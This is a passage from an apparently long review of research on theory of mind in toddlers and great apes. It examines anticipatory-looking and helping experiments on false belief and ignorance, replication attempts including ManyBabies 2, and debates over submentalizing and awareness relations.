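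The point about prediction is correct, but it also applies to the original experiment, as Southgate and her colleagues acknowledge in their later paper. The argument about the ball's last location has not held up as well. In *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski showed the original films to two-year-olds in Hamburg. Among the children who passed familiarization, ten of the 14 whose first test film was the seen-move one looked first at the correct window, compared with only two of the 16 whose first test film was the missed-move one.

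Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, reported in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (2022), in which children clearly did anticipate. They repeated a different task, introduced by Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues in 2017. A cartoon animal watches a mouse run through a forked tunnel into one of two boxes, then follows it into the tunnel, and the child can look at either exit before the animal comes out. There are ten familiarization trials, six seen-move trials and six missed-move trials, so researchers can discard a bad trial without excluding the child. In the original study, three- and four-year-olds' looking was 54% correct across both kinds of belief trial combined.

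Kaltefleiter and colleagues tested 185 children, many of them at more than one age. The table shows average scores based on where the children looked first and where they looked longer, with 50% as chance.

| Age | Familiarization | Seen move | Missed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% |

All nine scores differ significantly from chance. Children should have scored above 50% in both kinds of belief trial if they attributed a false belief, and about 50% in both if they recognized only ignorance. Instead, the children tended to look at the mouse's last location, whether or not the animal had seen it go there.

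Kaltefleiter and colleagues are reluctant to attribute everything to this habit. Among the 52-month-olds, those with higher seen-move scores also did better on two spoken false-belief tests (correlation 0.29, P = 0.031), but this is weak evidence because they checked several correlations. The 57 children who took the spoken tests passed an average of 1.35 out of two, yet children of this age scored below chance in the missed-move trials. Many could apparently reason about a false belief when asked, but did not show it in their gaze. This is a reason to distrust anticipatory looking as a measure, and it weakens any inference from a two-year-old's failure.

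### The wider record

Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy surveyed 65 studies of this kind in 2018. Kaltefleiter and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that the number of partial and failed repeats is growing fast. A count of successes and failures is rough, since an experiment with 20 children can count as much as one with 160.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Pamela Barone and colleagues is more useful because it looked for differences between the studies. As Kaltefleiter and colleagues report, it found better performance in violation-of-expectation experiments than in those that measured anticipatory looking or children's interactions with an adult. It also found that positive results came mainly from early studies with small samples. This pattern would be expected if small studies were published mostly when they worked. Early researchers may also have been more skilled at running their own procedures,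 but that doesn't explain why Kampis and colleagues failed to repeat the result with two of the original authors on the team.

The 1994 mouse task has a better replication record. Schuwerk and colleagues say that several laboratories have repeated its results with children aged three to five, possibly because the experimenter tells the children what Sam wants. Kulke and Rakoczy tested whether narration would help with the later tasks, but the original looking patterns still did not appear, according to FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies.

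### Whether the measures agree

If looking times, anticipatory gaze and helpful behaviour all reflect one early ability to attribute beliefs, children who do well on one measure should tend to do well on the others. Dörrenberg and colleagues tested this with 66 two-year-olds. Besides the window films, the children watched new ones in which an agent searched in a place that did or did not match her belief, while the researchers recorded their looking time and pupil size. In a game between the films, an experimenter pointed to one of two boxes and used a made-up name to ask for the object inside. For half the children, someone had swapped the objects while he was out, so the one he wanted was in the box he did not point to.

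Neither the window films nor the game reproduced the earlier findings. Children did look longer when the agent's search conflicted with her belief, but only if they saw that outcome before the other one. Pupil size depended on order in a similar way. The tasks were not systematically correlated with each other.

This counts against the idea of a single ability that all four measures detect well. It is weaker evidence that no such ability exists, because two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they depend on the same thing. Their correlation should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is how well a measure correlates with itself when repeated. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.2, their correlation should be at most 0.2, and a study of 50 children would detect a correlation of that size less than a third of the time.

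The reliability of the gaze measure may be lower still. In Dörrenberg and colleagues' data, children who looked at the correct window in one familiarization trial were less likely to do so in the other (correlation −0.36). The ball was on opposite sides in the two trials, so a child who kept looking to the same side would get one right and one wrong.

### Helping someone who pulls at the wrong box

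Researchers who distrusted looking measures had hoped that infants' actions would be clearer. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, had a man put a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. While the man either watched or was out of the room, a second experimenter and the infant moved the toy to the other box, and the experimenter locked both boxes. The man then pulled at the box where he had first put the toy but couldn't open it.

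The right way to help depends on why he is pulling. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the caterpillar, so the infant should get it from the other box. If he saw the move, he must have some other reason for wanting the first box open. Among 18-month-olds, 18 of 25 went to the box with the caterpillar when he had missed the move, and only four of 25 did when he had seen it. Among 16-month-olds, 20 of 25 went to that box when he had missed the move, and 11 of 25 did when he had seen it.

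The comparison between conditions matters because infants who went to the caterpillar simply because they liked it would do so in both. The samples were again selective, since another 18 of the older infants and 26 of the younger ones did not help at all, and others helped only with a parent's assistance. Including the assisted infants did not change the pattern.

Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that the infants had worked out the man's goal from his false belief. But an infant could behave this way by distinguishing knowledge from ignorance, without representing where the man thinks the toy is. A man who has put a toy away and doesn't know that it has moved probably wants the toy, so the infant can help by fetching it. A man who knows where the toy is and goes to the other box evidently wants something else.

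Beate Priewasser and colleagues' experiment with a third box that was always empty supports this reading. The helping effect may also be fragile. Dörrenberg and colleagues cite a study in which Diane Poulin-Dubois and Jessica Yott gave 18-month-olds a similar helping task and did not find the effect. The infants' performance on the task also did not correlate with their looking times in a false-belief task.

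## ManyBabies 2, a 37-laboratory test of knowledge and ignorance

The failed repeats did not settle the dispute, so researchers from both sides designed a new test together in ManyBabies 2. Its authors include Renée Baillargeon, who had defended the early findings, and Tobias Schuwerk and Dora Kampis, who had led failed attempts to repeat one of those findings. The project is one of several by ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers who run the same experiment in many laboratories at once.

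ManyBabies 2 was a registered report, which means the researchers submitted their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a journal before collecting any data, and the journal agreed in principle to publish the results whatever they turned out to be. This stops either side of the dispute from deciding afterwards which pattern of looking counts as a success. The toddlers produced a pattern that hadn't been predicted, though, and the format doesn't stop people from arguing about why.

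The consortium released the results as a preprint, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). The full manuscript is an appendix to the doctoral dissertation of a co-author, Zimmer, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), which lists it as under review at *Child Development*. Lancaster University's repository lists only the preprint, so the analysis may still change before journal publication.

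### Why knowledge came before belief

The consortium planned three stages of testing, ending with false belief. It would first check that new films led people to predict an action from an agent's goal, then test whether their predictions depended on what the agent had seen, and only then whether they depended on the agent's false belief. Children in several earlier experiments had failed to predict actions from goals, so researchers could not interpret their performance on beliefs. Nobody had yet used anticipatory looking to compare a knowledgeable agent with an ignorant one.

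Many researchers expected toddlers to manage this comparison. In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. They think children develop the idea of knowledge first, although philosophers have often treated knowledge as belief with something added, such as truth and good reasons, which would suggest the opposite order. They point out that children talk correctly about who knows something before they pass false-belief tasks, that adults judge what someone knows faster than what someone believes, and that other primates seem to track knowledge but not false belief (though some experiments on apes' gaze suggest otherwise). They also argue that attributing knowledge involves more than assuming that others share one's own view, since a child who doesn't know what is in a box can still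 understand that her mother does.

If they are right, a child may be able to tell knowledge from ignorance without being able to attribute a false belief, but not the other way round. A measure that fails to detect the simpler ability in toddlers is therefore unlikely to be much use for studying the harder one.

### A bear, a mouse and a forked tunnel

The films show a bear chasing a mouse, as the University of Copenhagen explains to parents in *Where will the bear go?* The mouse runs into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear watches from behind a fence and then follows through the tunnel. While the bear is out of sight, a viewer who expects it to go after the mouse should look at the exit near the mouse's box. In the four familiarization trials, the bear then comes out of that exit and knocks on the box,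 and the mouse jumps out.

The consortium tried out these trials on 65 toddlers and 42 adults. Toddlers looked first at the correct exit 68% of the time, and adults 69%. In Kampis and colleagues' replication, viewers of the original window films had done barely better than chance.

Each participant then saw two test trials, one for each condition. The main analysis used only the first trial, in case seeing it affected how participants watched the second.

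| What the mouse does | Bear in the knowledge condition | Bear in the ignorance condition |
|---|---|---|
| Runs into the tunnel | Watches | Watches |
| Comes out and hides in the first box | Watches | Is away |
| Stays in the first box | Leaves briefly and returns | Is away |
| Moves to the second box | Watches | Is away, and returns afterwards |

In both conditions, the bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes for 4 seconds. The bear never comes out, so participants get no feedback. The mouse makes the same movements in both conditions, but the bear is away longer in the ignorance condition. The consortium decided against lengthening the bear's absence in the knowledge condition because nothing would have happened on screen during the extra time.

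The first-look measure recorded the first exit a participant looked at for at least 150 milliseconds, counting only looks that began during the freeze. The other measure divided the time spent looking at the exit near the mouse by the total time spent looking at either exit. A toddler who looked at the exit near the mouse for 1.2 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds would score 60%.

The consortium predicted that participants would look more at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was than when it did not. It did not predict a particular score for the ignorance condition. A viewer might think that an ignorant bear could come out of either exit, or expect it to choose the wrong one, and might also look at the mouse's exit just because the mouse is there. Comparing the two conditions controls for this last tendency if it is equally strong in both.

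### Samples, Bayes factors and a simulation

Forty-seven laboratories tested 809 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 803 adults, with some laboratories testing both age groups. After exclusions, 521 toddlers from 37 laboratories and 703 adults from 34 laboratories remained. Toddlers who had looked at the wrong exit in the last familiarization trial stayed in the sample, which avoids the selection problem of the earlier repeats.

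For each age group and measure, the consortium compared a statistical model in which looking depended on the condition with one in which it did not. A Bayes factor above 3 would count as substantial evidence for a difference, and one above 10 as strong evidence. A Bayes factor below 1/3 would count as substantial evidence for no difference, and one below 1/10 as strong evidence. A non-significant result in an ordinary test cannot provide evidence for no difference. The model treated differences in the predicted and opposite directions as equally probable beforehand, so a high Bayes factor is evidence only that the conditions differ, not that they differ in the predicted direction.

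Before collecting data, the consortium simulated experiments in which 440 toddlers distinguished knowledge from ignorance, with effects ranging from small to large. On the first-look measure, 72% of 349 simulated experiments gave strong evidence for the effect, 6% gave substantial evidence, 14% were inconclusive and 8% favoured no effect. On the proportion measure, all 119 simulated experiments gave strong evidence for the effect.

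The simulation of the proportion measure was too optimistic about how much individual scores would vary. It used a typical spread of 5 to 10 percentage points around the average, but the uncertainty in the final results implies a spread closer to 40. With that much variation, a study with the real sample size would usually detect a 10-point difference between conditions but often miss a 5-point one.

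### Opposite results in toddlers and adults

In the last familiarization trial, both age groups looked in anticipation at the correct exit more than chance would predict, with Bayes factors above 1,000 on both measures. But in the fitted model, the toddlers' share of correct first looks fell from about 75% in the first trial to 61% in the fourth, while the adults' rose from just under half to 74%.

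The next table shows how much participants looked at the mouse's exit in the first test trial. These percentages also come from the fitted models.

| Group and measure | Knowledge | Ignorance | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first look | 62% | 40% | above 1,000 |
| Adults, proportion of looking | 58% | 38% | above 1,000 |
| Toddlers, first look | 57% | 69% | 2.4 |
| Toddlers, proportion of looking | 56% | 66% | 21.2 |

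As the consortium had predicted, adults looked more at the other exit when the bear was ignorant, although an ignorant bear has no obvious reason to choose the wrong one. The adults may have expected ignorance to lead to error, or treated the film as a false-belief story in which the bear would go to the box that the mouse had left.

The difference in how long the bear was away is unlikely to explain the adult result alone, since toddlers saw the same films and showed the opposite pattern. Adults also seem to have checked what the bear could see. As the mouse changed boxes, they looked back and forth between the two animals more often when the bear was there to watch, and those who did so more often in the knowledge condition also looked more at the mouse's exit afterwards. These results are good evidence that adults' gaze depends on what an agent has witnessed. However, adults could still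 be using a behaviour rule about where agents go after facing an object, and the test did not involve a false belief.

The toddlers' Bayes factor of 21.2 is strong evidence for a difference in the direction opposite to the one predicted. It can also be used to compare the original prediction with no difference. The prior probability that any difference would be in the predicted direction was 50%, and the results reduced this to about 0.2%. The Bayes factor for a difference in that direction is therefore about 21.2 × 0.002/0.5, or a little under 0.1, which means the data favour no difference over the predicted difference by roughly 10 to 1.

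The toddler results are inconclusive about what toddlers understand, but they are clear evidence against the prediction, so the preprint's abstract understates them by calling them "less conclusive" than the adult results. In an exploratory analysis of both test trials together, the Bayes factor for a difference between conditions rose to 147.1. The manuscript in Zimmer's dissertation says this suggests no effect of condition, which contradicts the number and looks like an error.

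### Why an ignorant bear drew more looks to the mouse

Toddlers of this age may not use what an agent has seen to predict where it will go. They may have just looked where they knew the mouse was, as children tended to do in a similar tunnel task by Kaltefleiter and colleagues. This would explain why they favoured the mouse's exit in both conditions, but not why they favoured it more in one than in the other.

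Boredom could account for the difference. The knowledge trial was the fifth in a row in which the bear watched the mouse hide and then went after it. If the decline during familiarization had continued for one more trial, about 55% of first looks and 57% of looking time would have gone to the correct exit. The actual figures were 57% and 56%. In the ignorance trial, the bear missed the hiding for the first time, which may have revived the toddlers' interest. The calculation assumes a steady decline, and the consortium offers boredom only as one of several speculations. But boredom fits the scores on both measures, and it requires only that toddlers noticed the ignorance trial was different, not that they considered what the bear knew.

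The longer absence in the ignorance condition may also have affected where toddlers looked. More time passed between the mouse's first hiding and the freeze, so toddlers may have forgotten the first box and looked more at the second. If so, the pattern should probably change with age, because memory improves between 18 and 27 months. The consortium found no good evidence of such a change.

The toddlers may instead understand ignorance but have found the films too hard to follow. As the mouse changed boxes, they shifted their gaze between the two animals about 1.3 times on average, against about 2.5 for adults, and they did not reliably do so more when the bear was watching. A toddler who keeps her eyes on the mouse may not notice that the bear saw it move. But toddlers who looked back and forth more often did not anticipate any differently, which is evidence against this explanation. The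 ignorance condition may also have been confusing because the bear's back was still visible through the door while it was supposed to be away.

The consortium also suggests that toddlers may have realized that the bear was lost and that the mouse knew this, and watched the mouse's exit because they expected the mouse to give its friend a signal. The consortium acknowledges that the data don't directly support this idea. Researchers would have concluded that toddlers understood ignorance if the toddlers had looked more at the mouse's exit in the knowledge condition, so drawing the same conclusion from the opposite result requires separate evidence. To test this, the consortium proposes making the two animals less cooperative, in which case toddlers should stop expecting a signal.

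The most reasonable conclusion is that this version of the task is unsuitable for measuring what toddlers know about ignorance. In the manuscript's introduction, which is written as if the results were still unknown, the consortium warned that a negative result would not show that toddlers cannot track knowledge. The films were not the simplest way to test the distinction between knowledge and ignorance, because the consortium wanted to reuse the same sequence of events to test false beliefs later. O'Neill's study and Powell and colleagues' pointing task also give some reason to think that two-year-olds respond to ignorance.

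The result doesn't support the claim that toddlers understand ignorance, because a toddler who lacked that understanding and got bored would produce much the same data. The study therefore changes little for the proposal that knowledge comes before belief. It matters more for anticipatory looking as a method. Toddlers did predict the bear's actions in familiarization, so defenders of the method can no longer blame every failure on films that don't prompt predictions. The consortium's next step with adults is to test false beliefs, but with toddlers it first has to find out what went wrong.

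### Robustness, reliability and validity

Testing more toddlers would not have solved these problems. In their review of a decade of ManyBabies projects, McMillan and colleagues distinguish robustness, reliability and validity. An effect is robust if it holds up across laboratories and samples. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results for the same infant from one occasion to the next. An interpretation is valid if the behaviour means what researchers take it to mean. Larger samples help establish robustness, but they do not by themselves make a measure reliable or an interpretation valid.

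The consortium's first project found a robust effect using an unreliable measure. Tests in 67 laboratories confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that many adults use with babies. A follow-up study found no evidence that infants with a stronger preference later had larger vocabularies. Because the preference measure had low reliability, this result is as hard to interpret as the lack of a link between Dörrenberg and colleagues' tasks.

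ManyBabies 2 has a similar problem. Toddlers as a group clearly anticipated the bear's actions in familiarization, but their individual scores there hardly predicted how much they looked at the mouse's exit in the test. The correlation was 0.15 in the knowledge condition and 0.11 in the ignorance condition. Each toddler's score comes from four seconds of looking, so testing more toddlers makes the average more precise but not the individual scores.

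More trials per child would in principle make the measure more reliable. If a single trial had a reliability of 0.15, the average of ten equally good trials would have a reliability of about 0.64. But toddlers' anticipation was already fading by the fourth trial, so later trials would probably not be as good.

A larger sample also can't make an invalid interpretation valid. If boredom lowered toddlers' scores in the knowledge condition, testing more toddlers would only measure the drop more precisely. Using 37 laboratories doesn't solve this problem either, because they all showed the same films.

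McMillan and colleagues recommend developing more reliable tasks and comparing several kinds of measure. For toddlers, ManyBabies 2 suggests simplifying the films so that the bear never leaves. In the ignorance condition, the bear could fall asleep or a screen could block its view. A spin-off project is also analysing pupil size to test whether children are surprised when the bear does something that does not fit its goal of following the mouse (Calignano, 2024). Researchers need to know whether toddlers' pupils respond to a violated expectation about the bear's goal before they use pupil size to study what toddlers think the bear knows.

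## Great apes that look where a mistaken person will search

When Kano, Krupenye and colleagues showed apes the window films that Southgate, Senju and Csibra had made for two-year-olds, most of the apes lost interest before the end, even when the researchers sped the films up (*Eye tracking uncovered great apes’ ability to anticipate*, 2017). Fights held their attention better. In an earlier film, a person in an ape costume had attacked people the apes knew, and one bonobo stopped drinking her juice to watch. The researchers therefore wrote a new plot but kept the design of the toddler experiment.

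Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed the new films to 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in Germany and Japan. Apes had repeatedly failed earlier false-belief tests, in which they had to make choices to get food. This time they tended to look where a man with a false belief would search.

### King Kong and two haystacks

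In the first film, a person in a gorilla suit, whom the researchers called King Kong, hits a man on the back and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man raises a stick, walks forward between the haystacks and strikes the one with Kong inside. The second familiarization trial repeats this with the other haystack.

In the test, Kong hides in one haystack and then moves to the other. The man either sees this move before he goes through a door to fetch his stick (the seen-move version) or leaves before it happens (the missed-move version). Kong runs away while the man is gone. The man comes back and walks forward between the two empty haystacks for 4.5 seconds while both haystacks flash and a bell rings. The film ends before he strikes. The researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first. In the second film, Kong steals the man's stone and hides it under one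 of two boxes, and the man reaches through a mesh towards the middle.

As in the toddler films, an ape that always looked at the object's first location, or always at its last, would be right in only one of the two versions. The man's movements did not reveal which side he was heading for, since twelve human adults who saw only his approach could not tell. Eye-tracking data also showed that the apes had watched what Kong did while the man was away.

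The table shows the apes' first looks, including those from a later repeat of the haystack film in which each ape saw the version it had not yet seen.

| Film and version | Where the man should search | Other place | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks, seen move | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Haystacks, missed move | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Boxes, seen move | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Boxes, missed move | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Haystacks repeated, seen move | 11 | 5 | 4 |
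| Haystacks repeated, missed move | 8 | 7 | 5 |

In the first showing of the haystack film, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first at the correct one (P = 0.098). In the box film, 17 of 22 did (P = 0.016), and in the repeat of the haystack film, 19 of 31 did (P = 0.28). If belief attribution produces a correct first look 70% of the time, as in the chocolate example, the three results together are about 156 times as likely under belief attribution as under chance. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it treats repeated looks by the same apes as independent.

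It also leaves out two sets of data. Eleven apes in Japan saw a longer cut of the box film, which the researchers treated as a pilot after five of the apes looked at neither box. In another version of the haystack film, Kong did the searching, and 28 of 41 apes looked at neither haystack. Across both showings, 19 apes did look at one of the two places. If their looks had split ten to nine, the overall ratio would fall from 156 to about 45, and chance would still be a poor explanation.

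The seen-move films provide much stronger evidence than the missed-move films. In the seen-move films, 29 of 40 first looks were correct, which favours belief attribution over chance by about 63 to 1. In the missed-move films, 27 of 43 were correct, and the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. Many toddlers and older children had scored below half in the missed-move version, apparently because they looked at the object's last location. The apes did not do that, and they scored above half in both versions, though not by much in the harder missed-move one.

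The apes' looks in the familiarization trials are harder to explain. Across the two original experiments, only 68 of 120 first looks (57%) went to the correct place when the man knew where the object was. Apes that understand beliefs should find a knowledgeable man at least as easy to predict as a mistaken one. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that some apes needed these trials to learn what the man was trying to do. They also repeated the combined analysis without the seven apes that had never looked at the correct place in a second familiarization trial, and the result was still significant (P = 0.017).

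The abstract's claim that three species "reliably" look in the right direction is too strong. Only one of the seven orangutans looked at either haystack in the first showing. Nine of 12 bonobos looked in the right direction with the haystacks, but only four of eight did with the boxes. The researchers found no significant difference between species, but they could hardly have detected one with such small groups.

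Krupenye and colleagues accept that an ape could pass by using the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. They think the apes are less likely to be using a learned rule because the scene, in which a man attacks a gorilla in a haystack, was new to them. But this rule is so general that a new setting does little to exclude it.

### A green shirt as a memory cue

Cecilia Heyes thought that even the rule might give the apes too much credit. In *Apes Submentalise* (2017), she praised the use of eye tracking and agreed that the apes had probably not just overlooked the stone's movements, but a record of what an animal watched does not show what it will remember later. She proposed that the apes in the box experiment saw the film as a pattern of colours and movements.

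The man wore a bright green shirt. During familiarization, a green shape was in the centre, a bell rang, the boxes flashed, and then one box moved. The box that moved was always the one that had held the stone while the green shape was in view. An ape interested in the moving box could learn to look there without understanding that the green shape was a man who wanted a stone.

Heyes suggested two ways the shirt's return could direct the ape's gaze in the test. It could act as a retrieval cue, bringing back a memory of where the stone was when the ape last saw green. Or the earlier arrangement of green shape, boxes and stone could act as a contextual cue, priming the ape to search a particular spot when the green shape reappeared. In experiments that contain only meaningless shapes, adult humans learn such links between spatial layouts and target locations without trying.

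Heyes's account gives the right answer in both versions of the film. When the green shirt leaves, the stone is under the second box in the seen-move version and under the first in the missed-move version, which is also where the man should think it is. But on her account, it makes no difference that the green shape is a man, so a coloured shape should guide the apes' gaze just as well. She proposed testing this with a film that uses a coloured shape instead of the man.

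### A semicircle in place of the man

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, made the film after discussing the details with Heyes. A green semicircle replaced the man and a grey triangle replaced Kong. The stone slid under the boxes as before, the green shape left and returned, and the boxes flashed to the sound of a bell. The researchers showed the film to 43 apes, including 26 from the original study.

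In the original, 22 of 30 apes looked at either box, but here only 22 of 43 did. Of these 22, 14 looked first at the box that had held the stone when green was last present (P = 0.28). Krupenye and colleagues concluded that the two memory processes are not enough to explain the apes' success with the human actor.

That conclusion depends on a difference between the results for the two films, but they tested each film only against chance. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another can easily come from the same underlying tendency. Comparing 17 of 22 with 14 of 22 gives a P value of about 0.51. This calculation treats the groups as separate although many apes were in both, but correcting for that is unlikely to make the difference significant. On the 70% assumption, 14 of 22 is nearly twice as likely if the shapes guided the apes' gaze as if the apes looked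 at random.

The drop in how many apes looked at either box is more suggestive, and the same kind of comparison gives a P value of about 0.09. Apes may have tried harder to predict a man's actions than a semicircle's movements. They may also have lost interest by the time the semicircle returned, although they had watched the earlier events about as closely as in the original film.

*Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes*, a reply to Heyes by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, also cites an older experiment. Apes watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the apes looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped, in its new position. When a mechanical claw replaced the hand, they looked at both objects equally. This is reasonable evidence that apes distinguish agents from machines when predicting goals, but the experiment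 did not involve a false belief.

Kano and colleagues also object that Heyes needs a different low-level process for each experiment, much as critics of behaviour rules object to lists of separate rules. This is a fair point about the ape research as a whole, but the control is still too small to tell whether her explanation of the box film is right. Krupenye and colleagues themselves say that the experiment leaves open whether apes take the actor's perspective or follow a rule about behaviour.

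### A barrier that only some apes had seen through

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, tried to exclude the rule by adding the logic of the goggles test to the box film. They followed a 2011 experiment by Senju, Southgate and colleagues, in which 18-month-olds wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that looked the same but that they could see through. The infants then watched a film in which an actor saw where an object was and put on a blindfold before the object disappeared from the scene. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, but not those who had worn the trick one, looked ahead to the object's old place, as if they expected the actor to search there by mistake.

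The researchers built two barriers for the apes from wheeled frames covered in white cloth and decorated with tinsel. The barriers looked identical from a distance, but up close an ape could see through only one of them. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape objects and food beside and behind one of the barriers, and gave a short reminder on the day of the test. Of the 47 apes, 23 were shown the opaque barrier and 24 the see-through one.

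All the apes then watched the same film. Kong hides an object under a box, and the man goes behind the barrier with his legs showing underneath. Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches towards the middle. An ape should expect him to try the first box if it thinks he saw nothing from behind the barrier, but should have no particular expectation if it thinks he saw everything, because the man would then know that the object has gone.

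Kano and colleagues used two measures, the first look and a looking score. The score is the time spent looking at the first box minus the time spent on the other, divided by the total. An ape that looked at the first box for 0.6 seconds and the other for 0.2 would score 0.5, and one that looked at both for the same time would score 0.

| Barrier the ape had experienced | First look at first box | First look at other box | Neither | Looking score compared with 0 |
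|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 7 | 6 | 10 | Higher (P = 0.019) |
| See-through | 6 | 11 | 7 | No significant difference (P = 0.42) |

The first looks did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.46), but the looking scores did (P = 0.033). The researchers tested the difference between groups directly, which they had not done in the inanimate control. Both groups watched the same film, so no colour or movement in it can explain why one group looked longer at the first box than the other group did.

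Heyes had raised more specific doubts about the infant version. The opaque blindfold might have distracted infants from the object's removal, the cloth might have resembled familiar household materials, or the experimenter might have behaved differently with the two blindfolds. Kano and colleagues checked that one group of apes had watched the object's movements and the barrier as much as the other group had, chose cloth the apes did not usually see, and had the same experimenter perform the same actions with each barrier.

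The statistical evidence is weaker than the design. First looks, the main measure in 2016, showed no clear effect here. The opaque condition repeats the missed-move film, and adding its first looks to the earlier ones gives 34 correct out of 56, which favours belief attribution over chance by only about 1.2 to 1. With two measures, the chance that at least one gives a P value below 0.05 when there is no real effect can be nearly 10%. Kano and colleagues reply that looking scores have been more consistent in human studies too, probably because these scores use the whole six seconds.

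The researchers also changed their analysis during data collection. The apes at one sanctuary first saw a film with a black barrier, which frightened one chimpanzee and was harder to see through than the white one. The researchers then used only the data from white barriers. Their reasons are sensible, and the apes at that sanctuary did not perform significantly differently from the rest, but such a change makes a P value of 0.033 less convincing.

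If the difference is real, it excludes any rule that depends only on what the ape sees the man do. For example, "people search where they last faced an object" gives the same prediction for both groups. The difference doesn't exclude a rule about lines of sight, because an ape could learn whether this barrier blocks a line between eyes and objects, and expect people to search the last place to which they had a clear line. Csibra, Lurz and Perner have made the same objection to other goggles tests. Kano and colleagues accept the objection, but cite evidence that chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors as a reason to think that apes distinguish seeing from direct lines of gaze.

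The ape results also don't rule out Butterfill and Apperly's minimal system, because it only has to track where the man last encountered the object. Kano and colleagues say the way to test it with apes is to give the man a false belief about what an object is, as Scott and Baillargeon did with toy penguins in a study of infants.

The barrier experiment would be more informative if Kong left the object under the second box. The expected result for the see-through group was no preference, which bored or confused apes would also show. With the object left in place, apes that think the man saw the move should look at the second box, while those that think he missed it should look at the first. The object itself might attract both groups to the second box, but comparing the groups would allow for that.

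### Helping a man who pulls at an empty box

Every experiment so far in this series measured gaze. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) instead adapted the helping game in which infants fetched a toy caterpillar. Thirty-four apes at Leipzig Zoo first learned to unlock two boxes. A man put an object in one box, and an assistant moved it to the other, either while the man watched or while he was away. The man then tugged at the first box, failed to open it and pushed both boxes within the ape's reach. The ape got a grape whichever box it unlocked, so it had no material reason to prefer one.

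When the man had missed the move, the apes chose the box with the object on 76.5% of trials, compared with 53.1% when he had watched it (P = 0.015). The apes should have unlocked the empty box for a man who knew that it was empty, but they chose at chance, as the 16-month-old infants had. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to recognize that someone wants to open an empty box.

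The infant experiment could not distinguish a false belief from ignorance, so Buttelmann and colleagues ran a second study with 29 of the same apes. In the ignorance condition, the man handed the object to the assistant, opened a box and left before she put the object anywhere, so he did not know where it was when he came back and tugged at the box he had opened. The apes chose the box with the object on 50.1% of trials, compared with 72.0% when the man had seen the object go into the box he was tugging at (P = 0.027).

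So the apes did not treat every ignorant man as someone searching for his property. This improves on the infant study, but it does not establish that the apes attributed a belief. An ape could reason that people look for things where they left them, that this man is trying to open the box where he left the object, and that he therefore wants it. This reasoning is still a kind of mind-reading, because it attributes a goal to the man, but it does not require the ape to consider how he represents the object or whether his view of the world is false. It also fits the ignorance condition, in which he had not left the object in the box.

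The assistant's behaviour may also have differed between conditions. When the man was going to be mistaken, she moved the object "sneakily", and in the first study she looked furtively at the door. The published procedure includes no such behaviour in the true-belief and ignorance conditions. This might have made the object more interesting to the apes, or its new hiding place easier to remember. Either effect would lead them to choose the box with the object more often in the false-belief conditions, as they did. Having the assistant behave the same way in every condition would settle whether this explains the result.

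Apes may have failed earlier tests because, as Kano and colleagues (2017) suggest, competing for food might make them too excited to show what they understand. In this task, and while watching films, their own reward did not depend on the answer. This could explain why the new results differ from those of the older choice tasks, but like the appeal to response difficulties in three-year-olds, it could be used to explain away almost any failure.

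### Macaques and awareness relations

Rhesus macaques gave a different result in a looking-time task reported by Marticorena, Ruiz and colleagues (2011) in *Monkeys represent others' knowledge but not their beliefs*. According to Kano and colleagues' summary of this line of work, when the actor knew where the object was, the monkeys looked longer if she searched in the wrong place, as Onishi and Baillargeon's infants had. When she had a false belief, they looked about as long whichever of the two places she searched.

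This result is a problem for the usual behaviour rule as well as for belief attribution. A monkey that expects people to search where they last saw something should pass the false-belief version, so if the rule were simple enough for any primate to have, macaques should have passed. They may have followed the rule but lost track of events in the longer condition. The result still shows that sceptics cannot assume every animal has the rule.

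Some researchers explain the pattern with awareness relations. *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2019) uses the term for attributing objectively true information to another mind, as opposed to representing ignorance or false belief as humans do. A monkey might link an agent to the fact that the fruit is in the left-hand box. While the link holds, the monkey expects the agent to search there. If the fruit moves when the agent isn't looking, the link no longer holds and nothing replaces it, so the monkey has no expectation about where the agent will search.

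An animal with only these relations would do well in the chimpanzee food competitions, because it would treat food differently when a rival lacks the relation to it. Under the definition used here, the animal would represent a mental state, since the relation carries information about what the agent has witnessed and guides a prediction. It would not represent false beliefs. The account resembles Phillips and colleagues' proposal that knowledge comes before belief.

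The three ape experiments matter here because awareness relations predict a null result in each.

| What the ape represents | Films of 2016 | Barrier film, opaque and see-through groups | Helping, mistaken and ignorant man |
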